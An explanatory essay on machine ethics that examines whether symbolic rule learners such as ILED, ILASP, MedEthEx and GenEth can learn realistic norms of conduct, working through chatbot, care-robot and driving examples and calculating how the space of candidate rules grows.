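# Can symbolic rule learners scale to realistic norms?

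## How a program learns rules of conduct from cases

Symbolic rule learners are machine learning programs that produce explicit if-then rules instead of numerical weights. In machine ethics, the field that tries to build ethical judgement into software, researchers use them to derive normative rules from cases. A normative rule classes an act as required, permitted, forbidden or unethical under stated conditions. A person describes situations and labels the conduct in each as acceptable or not, and the program searches for rules that reproduce the labels. Most demonstrations have been small, and researchers disagree on whether the method can handle norms of realistic breadth. Much of that disagreement depends on the details of how the learning works.

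Companies and professions already write down their norms, but these can be too vague for a program to apply. *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) gives the example of a customer-service code that promises correspondence which is "easy to understand, professional and accurate". A program cannot apply this promise until somebody spells out what counts as professional with a given customer, and experts cannot write these intermediate rules for every situation. However, they can usually judge a single answer, and a rule learner needs only those judgments from them.

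Programs learned rules of conduct from cases before this work on customer service. MedEthEx, a medical-ethics adviser that Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described in 2005, learned from dilemmas in which a competent adult patient refuses a recommended treatment. In its examples, each possible action had a score from −2 to 2 for how far it satisfied or violated each duty, and the program learned when one action takes precedence over another. Dyoub and colleagues doubt that anybody can put such numbers on duties, and their systems work from plain facts about the case instead.

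### The parts of a learning task

Both lines of work are based on inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that produces logical rules which, together with given background knowledge, explain labelled examples. The rules are built from predicates, which are named properties or relations, such as owns(person, object). Applying a predicate to particular things gives a statement that is true or false, such as owns(ann, bicycle).

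*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) introduces the method with an example about four people. Alice and Bob build Lego for a living, Claire and Dave are estate agents, Alice and Claire enjoy Lego, and only Alice is happy. The example is trivial, but it has the four parts of any inductive logic programming (ILP) task. The background knowledge is the facts and rules the learner starts with, here each person's job and who enjoys Lego. The examples are positive (Alice is happy) or negative (Bob, Claire and Dave are not). The language bias is a set of declarations, usually written by a person, that fix which predicates may appear in learned rules and how. Here, a rule must conclude that somebody is happy, and its conditions may concern jobs and the enjoyment of Lego. The hypothesis is the set of rules the learner proposes.

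A hypothesis must meet two conditions. Together with the background knowledge it must entail every positive example, which makes it complete, and it must entail no negative example, which makes it consistent. With B for the background knowledge, H for the hypothesis, and E⁺ and E⁻ for the positive and negative examples:

B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻.

The rule that all Lego builders are happy is complete, since it covers Alice, but it is inconsistent, since it covers Bob too. The rule that all estate agents are happy misses Alice and wrongly takes in Claire and Dave. Of the six candidates that Cropper and Dumančić test, one passes:

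```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and the capital A is a variable that stands for anybody. The part before `:-` is the head of the rule, and the part after it is the body.

Many systems take their language bias as a list of mode declarations. Each declaration allows one predicate in the head or the body of a rule, sets the types of its arguments, and may limit how often a rule can use it. A program can use the list to construct every rule that the bias allows. Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, call this set of rules the rule space. Other papers call it the hypothesis space, which is confusing because a hypothesis can be any selection of rules from the space. When several hypotheses fit the examples, many systems, including ILASP, return the shortest. After only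 one or two examples, the shortest rule tends to be far too broad, as the chatbot example below shows.

The two conditions are too strict for real data, because people mislabel cases and a learner that has to fit every label will fit its rules to the mistakes too. ILASP can therefore attach a penalty to each example and minimise the length of the hypothesis plus the penalties of the examples it fails to cover.

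### Norms with exceptions

The Lego rule has no exceptions, but most norms do. Answer set programming (ASP) is a rule language with defaults and exceptions. A solver computes the consistent sets of conclusions, called answer sets. ASP relies on the word "not", which means "not shown to be true" and so is weaker than "false". *Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents* (Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues, 2020) uses "not" to write a norm for a sales chatbot: claiming that a product is healthy is unethical unless a verified scientific certificate backs the claim.

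```
unethical(A) :- answer(A), claim(A), not verifiedcertificate(A).
```

Suppose the chatbot recommends a product as a healthy way to lose weight. The facts of the case list this as an answer that makes a claim, but they don't mention a certificate. The solver therefore treats the certificate as missing and concludes that the answer is unethical. If the facts also included a verified certificate, the solver would no longer reach that conclusion, even though the rule is the same. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because new information can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. The answer set also contains the grounds for the verdict, namely that the answer makes the claim and no certificate supports it. The interface that Dyoub and colleagues built shows these grounds to the user.

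Two more lines complete the program. One makes an answer ethical unless it is shown to be unethical, and the other prevents an answer from being both.

```
ethical(A) :- answer(A), not unethical(A).
:- ethical(A), unethical(A).
```

The first rule depends on what is not shown, and the second depends on the outcome of the first, which raises the question of how a solver avoids circular reasoning. In *Logic-based Learning of Answer Set Programs*, Law, Russo and Broda define an answer set through a test on a candidate set of conclusions. The test first replaces the variables in the rules with the objects in the case, which is called grounding. It then deletes every rule that has a condition "not p" where p belongs to the candidate, and removes the "not" conditions from the other rules. The remaining rules contain no "not", and the candidate is an answer set if it holds exactly the conclusions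 that follow from them.

In one candidate for the weight-loss claim without a certificate, the answer is unethical. This candidate contains no certificate, so the certificate rule stays and loses its "not" condition. The rule for ethical answers is removed because the candidate contains "unethical". The remaining rule yields "unethical", which matches the candidate, so the candidate passes. In a second candidate, the answer is ethical. Both rules stay and together yield "ethical" and "unethical", but the candidate doesn't contain "unethical", so it fails.

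A program can have one answer set, several, or none. When there are several, a learner needs a criterion for whether a hypothesis covers an example. A cautious learner requires the example to hold in every answer set, while a brave learner requires it to hold in at least one. The chatbot norms have a single answer set for each case, so both criteria give the same result.

Defaults suit norms because people hold norms in much the same form. Dyoub and colleagues' earlier paper gives the example of lying, which a default rule forbids except where telling the truth would violate another duty. Without "not", somebody would have to state for each case that none of the exceptions applies. Defaults also determine what the program concludes when information is missing, and whoever writes the rules should notice which conclusion each default produces. Missing information counts against the chatbot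 under the certificate norm but in its favour under the rule for ethical answers, so an unethical answer that no rule describes will pass as ethical.

### Six training cases for a chatbot

*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) combines ILP and ASP in a customer-service chatbot. The demonstration predates the spread of large language models, but it is compact, with only six cases in the whole course of learning. The chatbot starts with a few ethical rules, such as that giving customers incorrect information is unethical. A trainer then types in sample customer requests and replies, with a verdict on each reply. Once the sentences are converted into ASP facts, a learner called ILED looks for the missing rules.

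Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras (2014), in *Incremental Learning of Event Definitions with Inductive Logic Programming*, built ILED to learn definitions of events, such as two people fighting, from annotated video of a public space, rather than rules of conduct. Its advantage over its predecessor, XHAIL, is that it revises its rules as examples arrive in batches, called windows. XHAIL needs all the examples at once and starts again whenever somebody adds more. Dyoub and colleagues had earlier used XHAIL, which learned one rule about irrelevant advertising slogans in 1.7 seconds and three rules for three kinds of case in 9.4 seconds. The final search for a hypothesis took less than a tenth of a second for the single rule and 8.8 seconds for the three.

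For each new window, ILED checks whether the current hypothesis gives the right verdicts, and leaves it unchanged if it does. If the hypothesis misses an unethical answer, ILED builds the most specific rule that the case supports. The head of the rule is the verdict, and the body is every fact of the case that the language bias allows. ILED then replaces the names of particular things with variables and keeps the fewest conditions that still fit the examples. If the hypothesis wrongly classifies an acceptable answer as unethical, ILED adds a condition to the rule at fault. It never removes a rule or condition it has adopted, because that would require rechecking old cases repeatedly. As designed, each revision needs at most one pass through the old cases.

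The language bias in the chatbot experiment allows one head, unethical(V), and three predicates in the body besides the fact that V is an answer: no evidence supports V, V spreads a false belief, and V exploits emotions. The first is named `not_supportEvidence`, but in the experiment it is an ordinary predicate like the other two. Somebody has to supply all three as facts, and so makes a moral judgement about the answer before learning begins. If a rule may use each predicate once or leave it out, there are 2³ = 8 possible rules and 2⁸ = 256 possible hypotheses. Both numbers grow steeply with each added predicate.

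The table follows the six windows as Dyoub and colleagues report them.

| Window | Facts about the answer | Trainer's verdict | An answer is now unethical if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Healthy way to lose weight"; no supporting evidence | Unethical | it is an answer at all |
| 2 | Has supporting evidence | Not unethical | no evidence supports it |
| 3 | "Without our product you become fat"; exploits emotions; spreads a false belief | Unethical | (unchanged) |
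| 4 | Exploits emotions; spreads no false belief | Not unethical | no evidence supports it, or it spreads a false belief |
| 5 | Exploits no emotions; spreads no false belief | Not unethical | (unchanged) |
| 6 | Exploits emotions; spreads a false belief | Unethical | no evidence supports it, or it both spreads a false belief and exploits emotions |

In window 1 the learner has one bad answer to go on. The most specific rule that the case supports is

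```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), not_supportEvidence(V).
```

No acceptable answer has yet appeared that would make the condition about evidence necessary, so the learner omits it and adopts `unethical(V) :- answer(V)`, which classifies every possible reply from the chatbot as unethical. This is an absurd norm, but it is complete and consistent with the one case so far, and it is as short as a rule can be. Window 2 contains an acceptable answer, which the rule wrongly classifies as unethical. ILED then adds the missing condition from the longer rule, which it has kept in memory as support for the short one.

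The later windows are less consistent. Dyoub and colleagues report that window 3 leaves the hypothesis unchanged. Strictly, though, the current rule does not cover the case, because it requires the fact that evidence is missing and the case contains no such fact. The learner should therefore have added a second rule. Window 3 would be correct if the system assumed that evidence is missing whenever nobody mentions any, as an ASP default would have it. But then window 4 would be wrong, because nobody mentions evidence there either, and the rule would reject an answer that the trainer accepted. In window 6, the rule about false beliefs gains a condition even though it already covers the new answer and needs no revision.

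The two final rules are these:

```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), not_supportEvidence(V).
unethical(V) :- answer(V), spreadFalseBelief(V), exploitEmotions(V).
```

They fit all six verdicts, provided that missing evidence has to be stated as a fact. A strict run could have reached them. If the learner had formed the rule at window 3 that exploiting emotions is unethical, it would have had to add the false belief as a condition at window 4, where an answer exploits emotions but is acceptable. The reported sequence is probably better read as an illustration than as the log of a run.

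A more troubling problem is that the second rule is narrower than the cases require. None of the six answers spreads a false belief without also exploiting emotions, so the cases leave open whether doing only the first is acceptable. The final rule would not flag such an answer, whereas the shorter rule from window 4 would have. Yet when Dyoub and colleagues describe the norms, they call it unethical to spread the false belief that only a certain product can save the customer, and they don't mention emotions as a condition. The chatbot's starting rule against incorrect information may flag some such answers, if somebody marks them as incorrect.

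A later run has none of these gaps. In their 2020 paper, Dyoub and colleagues gave ILED five cases about health claims, with a language bias that covers the presence and absence of a claim and of a certificate. The first two answers make a claim without a certificate and are unethical, and from them the learner again infers that every answer is unethical. The third answer has a certificate, makes no claim and is acceptable, so the learner adds the condition that the certificate is missing. The fourth makes a certified claim and is also acceptable, which leaves the rule unchanged. The fifth has neither claim nor certificate and is acceptable, so the learner adds the condition that the answer makes a claim. The final rule, that an answer is unethical if it makes a claim without a certificate, is the norm that the team had also written by hand. At the third case, the learner could equally well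 have added the claim condition, but the fourth case would then have made it add the certificate condition, and the final rule would have been the same.

Neither run amounts to a test, because the 2019 examples were few and made up by the trainer, and Dyoub and colleagues report no accuracy on answers outside the training set. They left testing in real chats for future work. In *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues (2021) presented a prototype that watches a customer chat and flags unethical replies. When its rules yield no verdict, a human supervisor labels the reply and ILED learns from it. They say they had still tried it on only "a very small set of examples". The module that turns text into facts could handle simple sentences, and a person still had to write the mode declarations. They attribute the shortage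 of examples to the field being new and the material being private, and they set up a web application to collect more.

People want explicit rules despite these limits because anyone who knows the notation can read them, check them against cases and correct them. For example, a reader who finds the stray condition about emotions in the chatbot's second rule can delete it and work out beforehand which verdicts will change.

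## The claim that rule learners are confined to toy domains

Being able to read and correct a learned norm is worth little if learners only ever produce norms for tiny domains, such as a chatbot with three moral predicates. Sceptics think that this is where the method stops. Their argument has four premises:

1. The rule space explodes as the vocabulary grows, because each new predicate can combine with all the others in the body of a rule.
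2. Checking rules requires grounding, and the number of grounded rules explodes with the number of objects.
3. People must write the predicates for each domain.
4. Agents in the open world meet morally relevant features that nobody listed in advance.

The conclusion is that rule learners cannot supply the norms for such agents, for example a household robot or a general-purpose assistant.

These obstacles are separate, and solving one does not solve the others. A learner that could search an enormous rule space efficiently would still be useless in a hospital if nobody had written the hospital's predicates. Better algorithms and faster computers may reduce the computation needed for search and grounding, but writing predicates takes mostly human labour. Neither better algorithms nor faster computers help when a feature is missing from the vocabulary, because no rule can mention it.

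### Has not, cannot yet, cannot ever

"Cannot" is ambiguous here. On the weakest reading, it means that no rule learner has yet learned the norms of a realistic domain. This historical claim does not depend on any of the four premises. Supporting it requires only a definition of "realistic" and a survey of the rule learners people have built, and one counterexample would refute it.

A stronger reading is that existing learners cannot scale to realistic domains. A problem with the rule space, grounding or predicates would be enough to establish this if it is severe enough. Exponential growth in the rule space is a severe enough problem only if the space becomes unmanageable at the vocabulary a realistic domain needs and the learner cannot skip most of it. The same test applies to grounding, but with the number of objects in one case instead of the size of the vocabulary. A dispute between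 a nurse and a patient may involve a dozen objects. For predicates, the labour has to cost more than a hospital or company would pay for a set of norms it can inspect.

The strongest reading of the claim is that no symbolic rule learner could ever scale to realistic norms. For that to be true, the obstacles of search, grounding and labour would have to hold for every possible algorithm and every possible source of predicates, which nobody could show by measuring today's systems. The open-world premise looks more promising for the sceptic because it does not depend on any particular algorithm, but it also requires the assumption that the vocabulary stays fixed once the system is in use.

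Not every rule learner needs a list of morally relevant features in advance. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that starts without one and works out principles in a dialogue with an ethicist. If two cases have the same features to the same degree but the ethicist gives them opposite verdicts, the program detects a contradiction. The ethicist then has to name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale for an existing one. A new case can also introduce features. In an example about when a car should take control from its driver, the program began with three features: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. The ethicist then entered a case in which the driver was speeding to a hospital, which added two more features, the speed limit and imminent harm to people.

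So a rule learner can, in principle, recover from a missing feature. This is still difficult in practice because a contradiction appears only after somebody has labelled both cases, and a person then has to work out how they differ. The procedure doesn't help a robot that meets a new situation with nobody to ask.

### What would count as a realistic domain

The weakest version of the claim depends on the definition of "realistic", which should not be chosen to match what learners can do. The definition below uses six features that anyone can measure.

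| Feature | What to measure | Realistic if |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Predicates that learned rules may use | At least 100 |
| Norms | Separate norms that the domain needs | At least 50 |
| Exceptions | Longest chain of exceptions to exceptions | At least 2 |
| Relations | Norms that depend on how people stand to each other, such as doctor and patient | Present |
| Time | Norms that depend on order, duration or deadlines | Present |
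| Input | The form in which cases reach the system | Text, images or sensor data |

The rule "Keep your promises" has an exception depth of 0. Adding an exception for promises that would injure somebody if kept makes the depth 1. Adding an exception to that exception, so that the promise still binds if the person has knowingly accepted the risk, makes it 2.

The figures of 100 and 50 are judgement calls, and are probably low for a hospital's full code of conduct. At present, halving both would not change how any of the systems described below is classified. The open world is deliberately left off the list because a hospital ward could have hundreds of norms and still be a closed setting, if its staff could list in advance everything that matters. A learner could handle a realistic domain and still fail in the open world.

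### How small the demonstrations are

The oldest of these systems is MedEthEx, a medical-ethics adviser. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes its domain, in which a doctor whose patient refuses treatment can accept the refusal or try again. Three duties bear on the choice: preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Only 18 cases are possible (2 × 3 × 3), because the refusal is either fully autonomous or not, and the harm and the lost benefit each have three levels.

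The team trained MedEthEx on four of the 18 cases and used the same four with the actions swapped as negative examples. The program learned four rules, each of which compares two actions and sets a minimum for the difference between them on each duty. Under one rule, an action is preferable if it does at least one point better at preventing harm and no more than two points worse on autonomy. Under the four rules together, the doctor should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if it would lead to any harm or to a large loss of benefit. Anderson and colleagues report that these rules cover the other 14 cases too.

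The result is less impressive once one counts the cases each rule covers. Taken in order, the four rules account for nine, two, six and one of the 18 cases, and each training case comes from a different one of these groups. Four cases drawn at random would include one from each group only about 3.5% of the time. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how many cases a learner would need if they were not so well chosen. The domain is also small enough that the ethicist could have labelled all 18 cases.

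EthEl, a system for eldercare, decides when to remind a patient to take medication and when to tell a supervisor about a refusal. It involved no new learning at first, though it is sometimes listed as a further example of rule learning. According to Anderson and Anderson's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, it reuses the principle from MedEthEx, with notifying the supervisor in place of trying again. The pair later used GenEth to learn a separate principle for medication reminders, with three duties and three rules. Their *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* describes a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. It also follows an imaginary eldercare robot through its rounds as it fetches books and calls nurses. A later article by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) covers eldercare in simulation and on a real robot.

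GenEth has had the most serious test of the group. Its developers put 28 questions from four domains to five ethicists, who agreed with the program's answer 123 times out of 140, or 88%. A majority agreed with the program on every question. However, about 60% of the questions came from the program's training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without this ethicist, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85%. Anderson and Anderson do not report the four outside ethicists' rate of agreement on the new questions alone, which would be the most informative figure.

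The driving example also shows what six training cases can leave out. GenEth learned five rules from them, including one that prefers whichever action better keeps the car in its lane and another that prefers whichever better prevents imminent harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the assisted-driving system would steer the car back towards the pedestrian if it took control. The lane rule favours taking control and the harm rule favours not taking it, so the principle ranks each action above the other. The method guarantees that the principle is complete and consistent for the six training cases, but not for an easily foreseen case like this one. GenEth's developers acknowledge that so few cases do not cover everything an assisted-driving system should do.

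File sharing has produced a richer set of norms than medicine. *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011) starts from a system in which agents hold blocks of a file and must share one block before they download another. VIP agents are exempt. A designer writes six rules and a use case, which lists seven events in order and the violations that should or should not follow. If the rules give the wrong outcome, the learner looks for the smallest revision that gives the right one.

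The learner's first proposal satisfied the use case but produced unwanted violations at almost every step, because the designer had ruled out only a few specific violations. After the designer tightened the use case, the learner corrected a mistaken variable in one rule, added the VIP exception to another, and wrote a new rule that defines misuse. This took 23 seconds on a desktop computer of the time.

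*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) describes a care robot with two tasks, each with six labelled examples and one learned rule. In one task, a resident named Carla asks the robot to take insulin for her from another resident, Dave. The robot learns that this is unethical unless the facts show that Dave is not diabetic. This is a sensible default, since it protects Dave when information is missing. But the language bias has no predicate for Dave's consent or for how badly Carla needs the insulin, so the rule does not classify taking insulin from a non-diabetic resident as unethical even if he refuses to hand it over.

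The other task concerns residents who want to leave their rooms during the COVID-19 pandemic. The learned rule forbids the robot from helping a resident go out at a time when the resident is positive. Dyoub and colleagues then imagine that a resident named Sara tested positive two days ago, and they expect the robot to refuse to take her to the gym. The rule alone does not produce that refusal, because it applies only when the positive result and the outing fall at the same time point. In one training example, the teacher even accepts an outing at time 3 for a resident who was positive at time 2. Somebody would have to add a rule about how long a positive test counts, because the robot did not learn one from the time-stamped examples.

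The most recent system is also one of the smallest. *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts* (Wang, Li and Bao, 2024) trains a mental-health chatbot for teenagers on a single sentence, in which a user reports being very sad and wanting to die. The paper calls this scenario a "toy ethical dilemma". A parser turns the sentence into two predicates, one for being sad and one for wanting to die. People then give conflicting advice about the reply, with some saying the chatbot should restrain the user and others maliciously saying it should encourage the user. ILED, the incremental learner behind the customer-service chatbot, fails on contradictory labels, so the team built a version that scores each rule by the number of examples that support it minus the number that conflict with it. The rule it keeps is to restrain a user who wants to die. This scoring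 is in effect a vote, so the learner would have kept the opposite rule if most of the advice had been malicious.

The table puts these systems side by side. A dash means that there is no figure.

| System | Predicates or features | Labelled examples | Learned rules | Run time | Who produced the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx, Anderson and colleagues | 3 scored duties | 4 cases, and the same 4 reversed | 4 | – | An ethicist scored the duties and chose the right action |
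| EthEl, Anderson and Anderson | The same 3 duties | None of its own | None of its own | – | As for MedEthEx |
| GenEth for driving, Anderson and Anderson | 5 scored duties | 6 cases, and the same 6 reversed | 5 | – | An ethicist named and scored the features |
| GenEth for medication reminders, Anderson and Anderson | 3 scored duties | – | 3 | – | An ethicist worked with the program |
| File sharing, Corapi and colleagues | About 9 terms for events, states and roles | 1 use case with 7 events | 1 new, 2 revised | 23 seconds | A designer wrote the starting rules, use case and language bias |
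| Care robot, insulin, Dyoub and colleagues | 1 condition | 6 | 1 | – | A human teacher helped to annotate the cases |
| Care robot, COVID-19, Dyoub and colleagues | 2 conditions | 6 | 1 | – | As for insulin |
| Teenagers' chatbot, Wang and colleagues | 2 conditions | 1 sentence with conflicting advice | 1 | – | A parser produced the facts, people gave the advice |

None of these systems comes near 100 predicates or 50 norms, but they do better on the variety of norms they can express. The file-sharing rules include relations between agents, the order of events and an exception, and the teenagers' chatbot starts from text, though only one sentence. Most features of a realistic domain have therefore appeared in at least one system, but never together or at scale. The main gap is exceptions to exceptions. The survey leaves out access-control policies, runway safety rules and robots that learn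 norms from people, which need separate treatment.

The ratio of rules to cases is another warning sign. MedEthEx learned four rules from four cases, and GenEth learned five from six. At that ratio, a large domain would need almost as many rules as cases. The ratio would probably fall, because both teams picked cases that differed as much as possible, and more ordinary cases would often fit an existing rule. But no result in the table shows a few rules summarising many moral cases, as a realistic learner's rules would have to.

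### Scarce cases or a computational wall

Small demonstrations do not prove that larger ones would fail. The developers had other reasons to keep their demonstrations small, and some state those reasons. Anderson and colleagues chose an ethical theory with four duties over one with seven because it was more manageable, and they chose medicine because its ethicists agree more often. They wanted to show that a program could derive a principle for weighing duties at all. Corapi and colleagues needed a case small enough to print in full.

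Labelled moral cases are also scarce. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) gives this as a reason for using ILP, which can generalise from a few examples where statistical methods need many. GenEth's developers make the same point about cases on which ethicists agree. On this view, the method was meant for small sets of examples, and the demonstrations are small because few cases are available.

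This reply has some support, because the size of the rule space was not what kept these domains small. A rule in MedEthEx sets one of nine possible minimums for each of three duties, so there are 9³ = 729 possible rules. The driving example has two more duties and, with the scales that its six cases use, 18,225 possible rules. This 25-fold increase fits the sceptic's first premise, but a computer can easily go through 18,225 rules. The care robot's two tasks are smaller still.

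Wang and colleagues also ran their learner on a much larger dataset unrelated to norms. They took 1,000 examples from annotated video of people meeting, moving together or fighting, and replaced a small share of the labels with wrong ones. With 0.1% of the labels wrong, the learned rules had an F1 score of 0.933 on held-out examples. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of events that the rules find, and a perfect score is 1. Since the learner handled 1,000 video examples, it could presumably have handled more than one sentence from a teenager.

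In the same experiment, however, the score fell to 0.664 when 1% of the labels were wrong. Moral verdicts are likely to conflict more often than that, since the ethicists in the GenEth test rejected 12% of the program's answers even in domains its developers had picked for consensus. A learner given more moral cases would have to cope with more disagreement as well as more data.

Scarcity also overlaps with the sceptic's explanation. These systems are short of cases that somebody has already translated into predicates, not only of verdicts, which people give readily. An ethicist who trains MedEthEx has to score every duty for both actions before giving a verdict. To that extent, the shortage of examples results from the labour described in premise 3. A larger vocabulary makes the shortage worse, since a learner with more predicates needs more cases to tell the candidate rules apart.

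Limiting the system to cases on which experts agree does not answer the sceptic either. Anderson and Anderson argue that machines should not act where ethicists have reached no consensus, even if people would like to use them there. This may be good policy, and it would justify a narrow domain. But an assistant in the open world cannot choose which situations its users bring to it, so following the policy would mean keeping the system out of the open world, which is the setting the argument is about.

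There is too little evidence on computing time to decide the matter. Of these teams, only Corapi and colleagues report a run time, and 23 seconds is not obviously fast for six starting rules and seven events. They say the time grows with the number of rules, time steps and errors, and especially with the language bias, and that they would need more experiments to find out which of these matters most. A direct test would keep the norms and the cases fixed and add irrelevant predicates until the learner slowed down or began to choose the wrong rules. None of the teams in the table ran such a test on its norms.

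## How the number of candidate rules grows

The size of a learner's rule space can be found with a short calculation, without running the learner. The sceptic's first premise depends on this calculation.

### Counting the rules

Logicians call a single condition in the body of a rule a literal. It consists of a predicate, a variable in each of its argument places, and possibly a "not". Suppose that there are p predicates with a arguments each, and that a rule may use v different variables. Any variable can fill any place, so each predicate gives vᵃ literals, and allowing "not" doubles the total:

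L = 2 × p × vᵃ

A body is a set of literals whose order does not matter. If C(L, i) stands for the number of ways to choose i literals out of L, the number of bodies with at most m literals is

C(L, 0) + C(L, 1) + … + C(L, m).

Multiplying this by the number of possible heads gives the size of the rule space. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) proves a version of this formula for rules without negation.

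The customer-service chatbot had three moral predicates with one argument each, one variable and no negation. That makes three literals and 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8 bodies. A hospital might need 200 predicates, and if each can also appear negated, there are 400 literals. The number of bodies with exactly five literals is then C(400, 5), or about 83 billion. Removing those that require both a fact and its opposite leaves about 81 billion.

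| Predicates (one argument, "not" allowed) | Up to 3 literals | Up to 4 literals | Up to 5 literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,351 | 6,196 | 21,700 |
| 100 | 1.3 million | 66 million | 2.6 billion |
| 200 | 10.7 million | 1.06 billion | 84 billion |

The table does not quite support the sceptic's first premise as worded, because with a fixed limit on body length the rule space grows polynomially with the vocabulary, not exponentially. Doubling the number of predicates multiplies the number of five-literal bodies by about 2⁵ = 32. Growth becomes exponential only if bodies may be as long as the vocabulary allows. Each predicate can then be present, negated or absent, so 200 predicates give 3²⁰⁰ bodies, or about 10⁹⁵.

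Relations increase the number of candidate rules further. A norm about confidentiality may involve a nurse, a patient and a relative, so it needs three variables. A two-argument predicate such as treats(X, Y) then gives nine literals, compared with one for a one-argument predicate with one variable. If all 200 predicates took two arguments, there would be 3,600 literals and about 5 × 10¹⁵ five-literal bodies, about 60,000 times as many as before. Types can remove most of this growth. If the language bias allows only staff to treat and only patients to receive treatment, and a rule has one variable of each type, the predicate can be filled in only one way. But a norm about one nurse handing a patient over to another needs two variables for staff, which brings back part of the growth.

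Norms also mention particular things, such as a named drug or a locked ward. A common way to represent these is to add one predicate for each name. *Learning programs with magic values* (2022) shows that, with D predicates, c names, m literals in a rule and n rules in a hypothesis, this can multiply the number of hypotheses by ((D + c)/D)ᵐⁿ. Adding 50 drug names to 200 predicates can roughly triple the number of candidates for a single five-literal rule. For a hypothesis of 50 such rules, the number of candidates can grow by a factor of about 10²⁴.

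### From rules to sets of rules

A learner has to choose a set of rules, called a hypothesis. Each of N candidate rules can be in the set or out of it, so there are 2ᴺ possible hypotheses. The chatbot's eight candidate rules give 256 hypotheses, and 84 billion candidate rules give a number with about 25 billion digits. ILASP, the learner that returns the shortest hypothesis, allows all of these sets. *Making sense of sensory input* (2019) describes a rival system that limits the number of rules in a hypothesis. Even with a limit of 50, 84 billion candidates allow about 10⁴⁸² hypotheses.

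No learner could try these one by one, and ILASP does not. It first writes out the whole rule space from the language bias. As *Inducing game rules from varying quality game play* (2020) explains, it then gives each rule a switch. If the sales chatbot's certificate norm were number 17 on the list, it would look roughly like this:

```
unethical(A) :- answer(A), claim(A), not verifiedcertificate(A), active(17).
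```

The rule has an effect only if active(17) is true. ILASP passes the switchable rules, the background knowledge and the examples to Clingo, an answer set solver, which finds the switches to turn on so that the rules give the right results on the examples with the fewest literals. Learning thus becomes a search for an answer set, and Clingo can use techniques developed over decades to discard large groups of bad combinations at once.

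### What each version of ILASP improved

ILASP is a series of algorithms, each fixing a weakness of the one before. The first, ILASP1, tries hypotheses in order of length. At each length, it finds every hypothesis that covers the positive examples but gets a negative one wrong, forbids each of these individually, and then looks for one that is left. The number to forbid can be huge. ILASP2 finds one hypothesis at a time and, if it gets a negative example wrong, works out why. It then excludes all hypotheses that fail for the same reason, which made it orders of magnitude faster than ILASP1 on tasks with negative examples.

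Both versions give the solver all the examples at once, so its problem grows with every example, even though many are redundant. ILASP2i starts with an empty hypothesis and looks for one example that the hypothesis gets wrong. It adds that example to a set, learns a new hypothesis from the set, and repeats until no errors remain. On tasks with hundreds of examples, it could be more than 100 times faster than ILASP2.

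ILASP2i loses this advantage when some cases are mislabelled. The learner may then ignore an example and incur a penalty. A single penalty is seldom large enough to justify a longer hypothesis, so ILASP2i has to collect many similar examples before their combined penalties do. ILASP3 therefore translates an example into conditions on the switches, for instance that at least one of certain rules must be on. It then checks which other examples depend on the same conditions and counts their penalties too.

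Law and colleagues summed up this progress in 2020:

| Copes with | ILASP1 | ILASP2 | ILASP2i | ILASP3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative examples | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many examples | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mislabelled examples | No | No | No | Yes |
| A large rule space | No | No | No | No |

The last row has the same cause in every column, which is that each version begins by computing the rule space in full.

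*Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (Law, 2021) presents the method behind ILASP3 in general form and introduces ILASP4. The learner repeatedly finds the best hypothesis under its current constraints, searches for an example that this hypothesis gets wrong, derives a new constraint from the example, and optionally applies the constraint to similar examples.

On the chatbot's eight rules and six cases, the loop would start with the shortest hypothesis, which is empty. It fails on the first case, an unethical answer that lacks evidence. Only two of the eight rules classify that answer as unethical: the rule that every answer is unethical, and the rule that an answer without evidence is. The hypothesis must therefore contain one of them. The learner tries the first rule because it is shorter, but that rule contradicts the second case, so the learner bans it and adopts the rule about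 evidence. The third case, an unethical answer that exploits emotions and spreads a false belief, requires another rule. A rule about emotions alone and a rule about false beliefs alone are equally short. If the learner tries the emotions rule first, the fourth case refutes it, and the rules about evidence and false beliefs then fit all six cases.

The loop needs only four constraints, and the last two cases add none. Of the 256 hypotheses, 24 fit all six cases. The loop finds the shortest of these, under which an answer is unethical if no evidence supports it or if it spreads a false belief. ILED, the learner in the original experiment, ended with a longer and narrower second rule.

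ILASP3 derives constraints that capture exactly which hypotheses cover an example, and these can become extremely long. ILASP4 uses shorter constraints that every correct hypothesis must meet but that some incorrect ones meet too, so it may have to process the same example more than once. This trade-off usually saves time. In one of Law's tests, the task was to learn which graphs have a round trip that visits every node once, from 120 graphs with 5% of the labels wrong. ILASP2i did not finish within 30 minutes, ILASP3 took 68 seconds, and the faster of two ILASP4 variants took 22. In another series on the same problem, accuracy stayed well above 90% with enough examples, even when 20% of the labels were wrong. This is encouraging after the steep fall in accuracy that Wang and colleagues saw with 1% of labels wrong, although Law's tests used graphs rather than moral cases.

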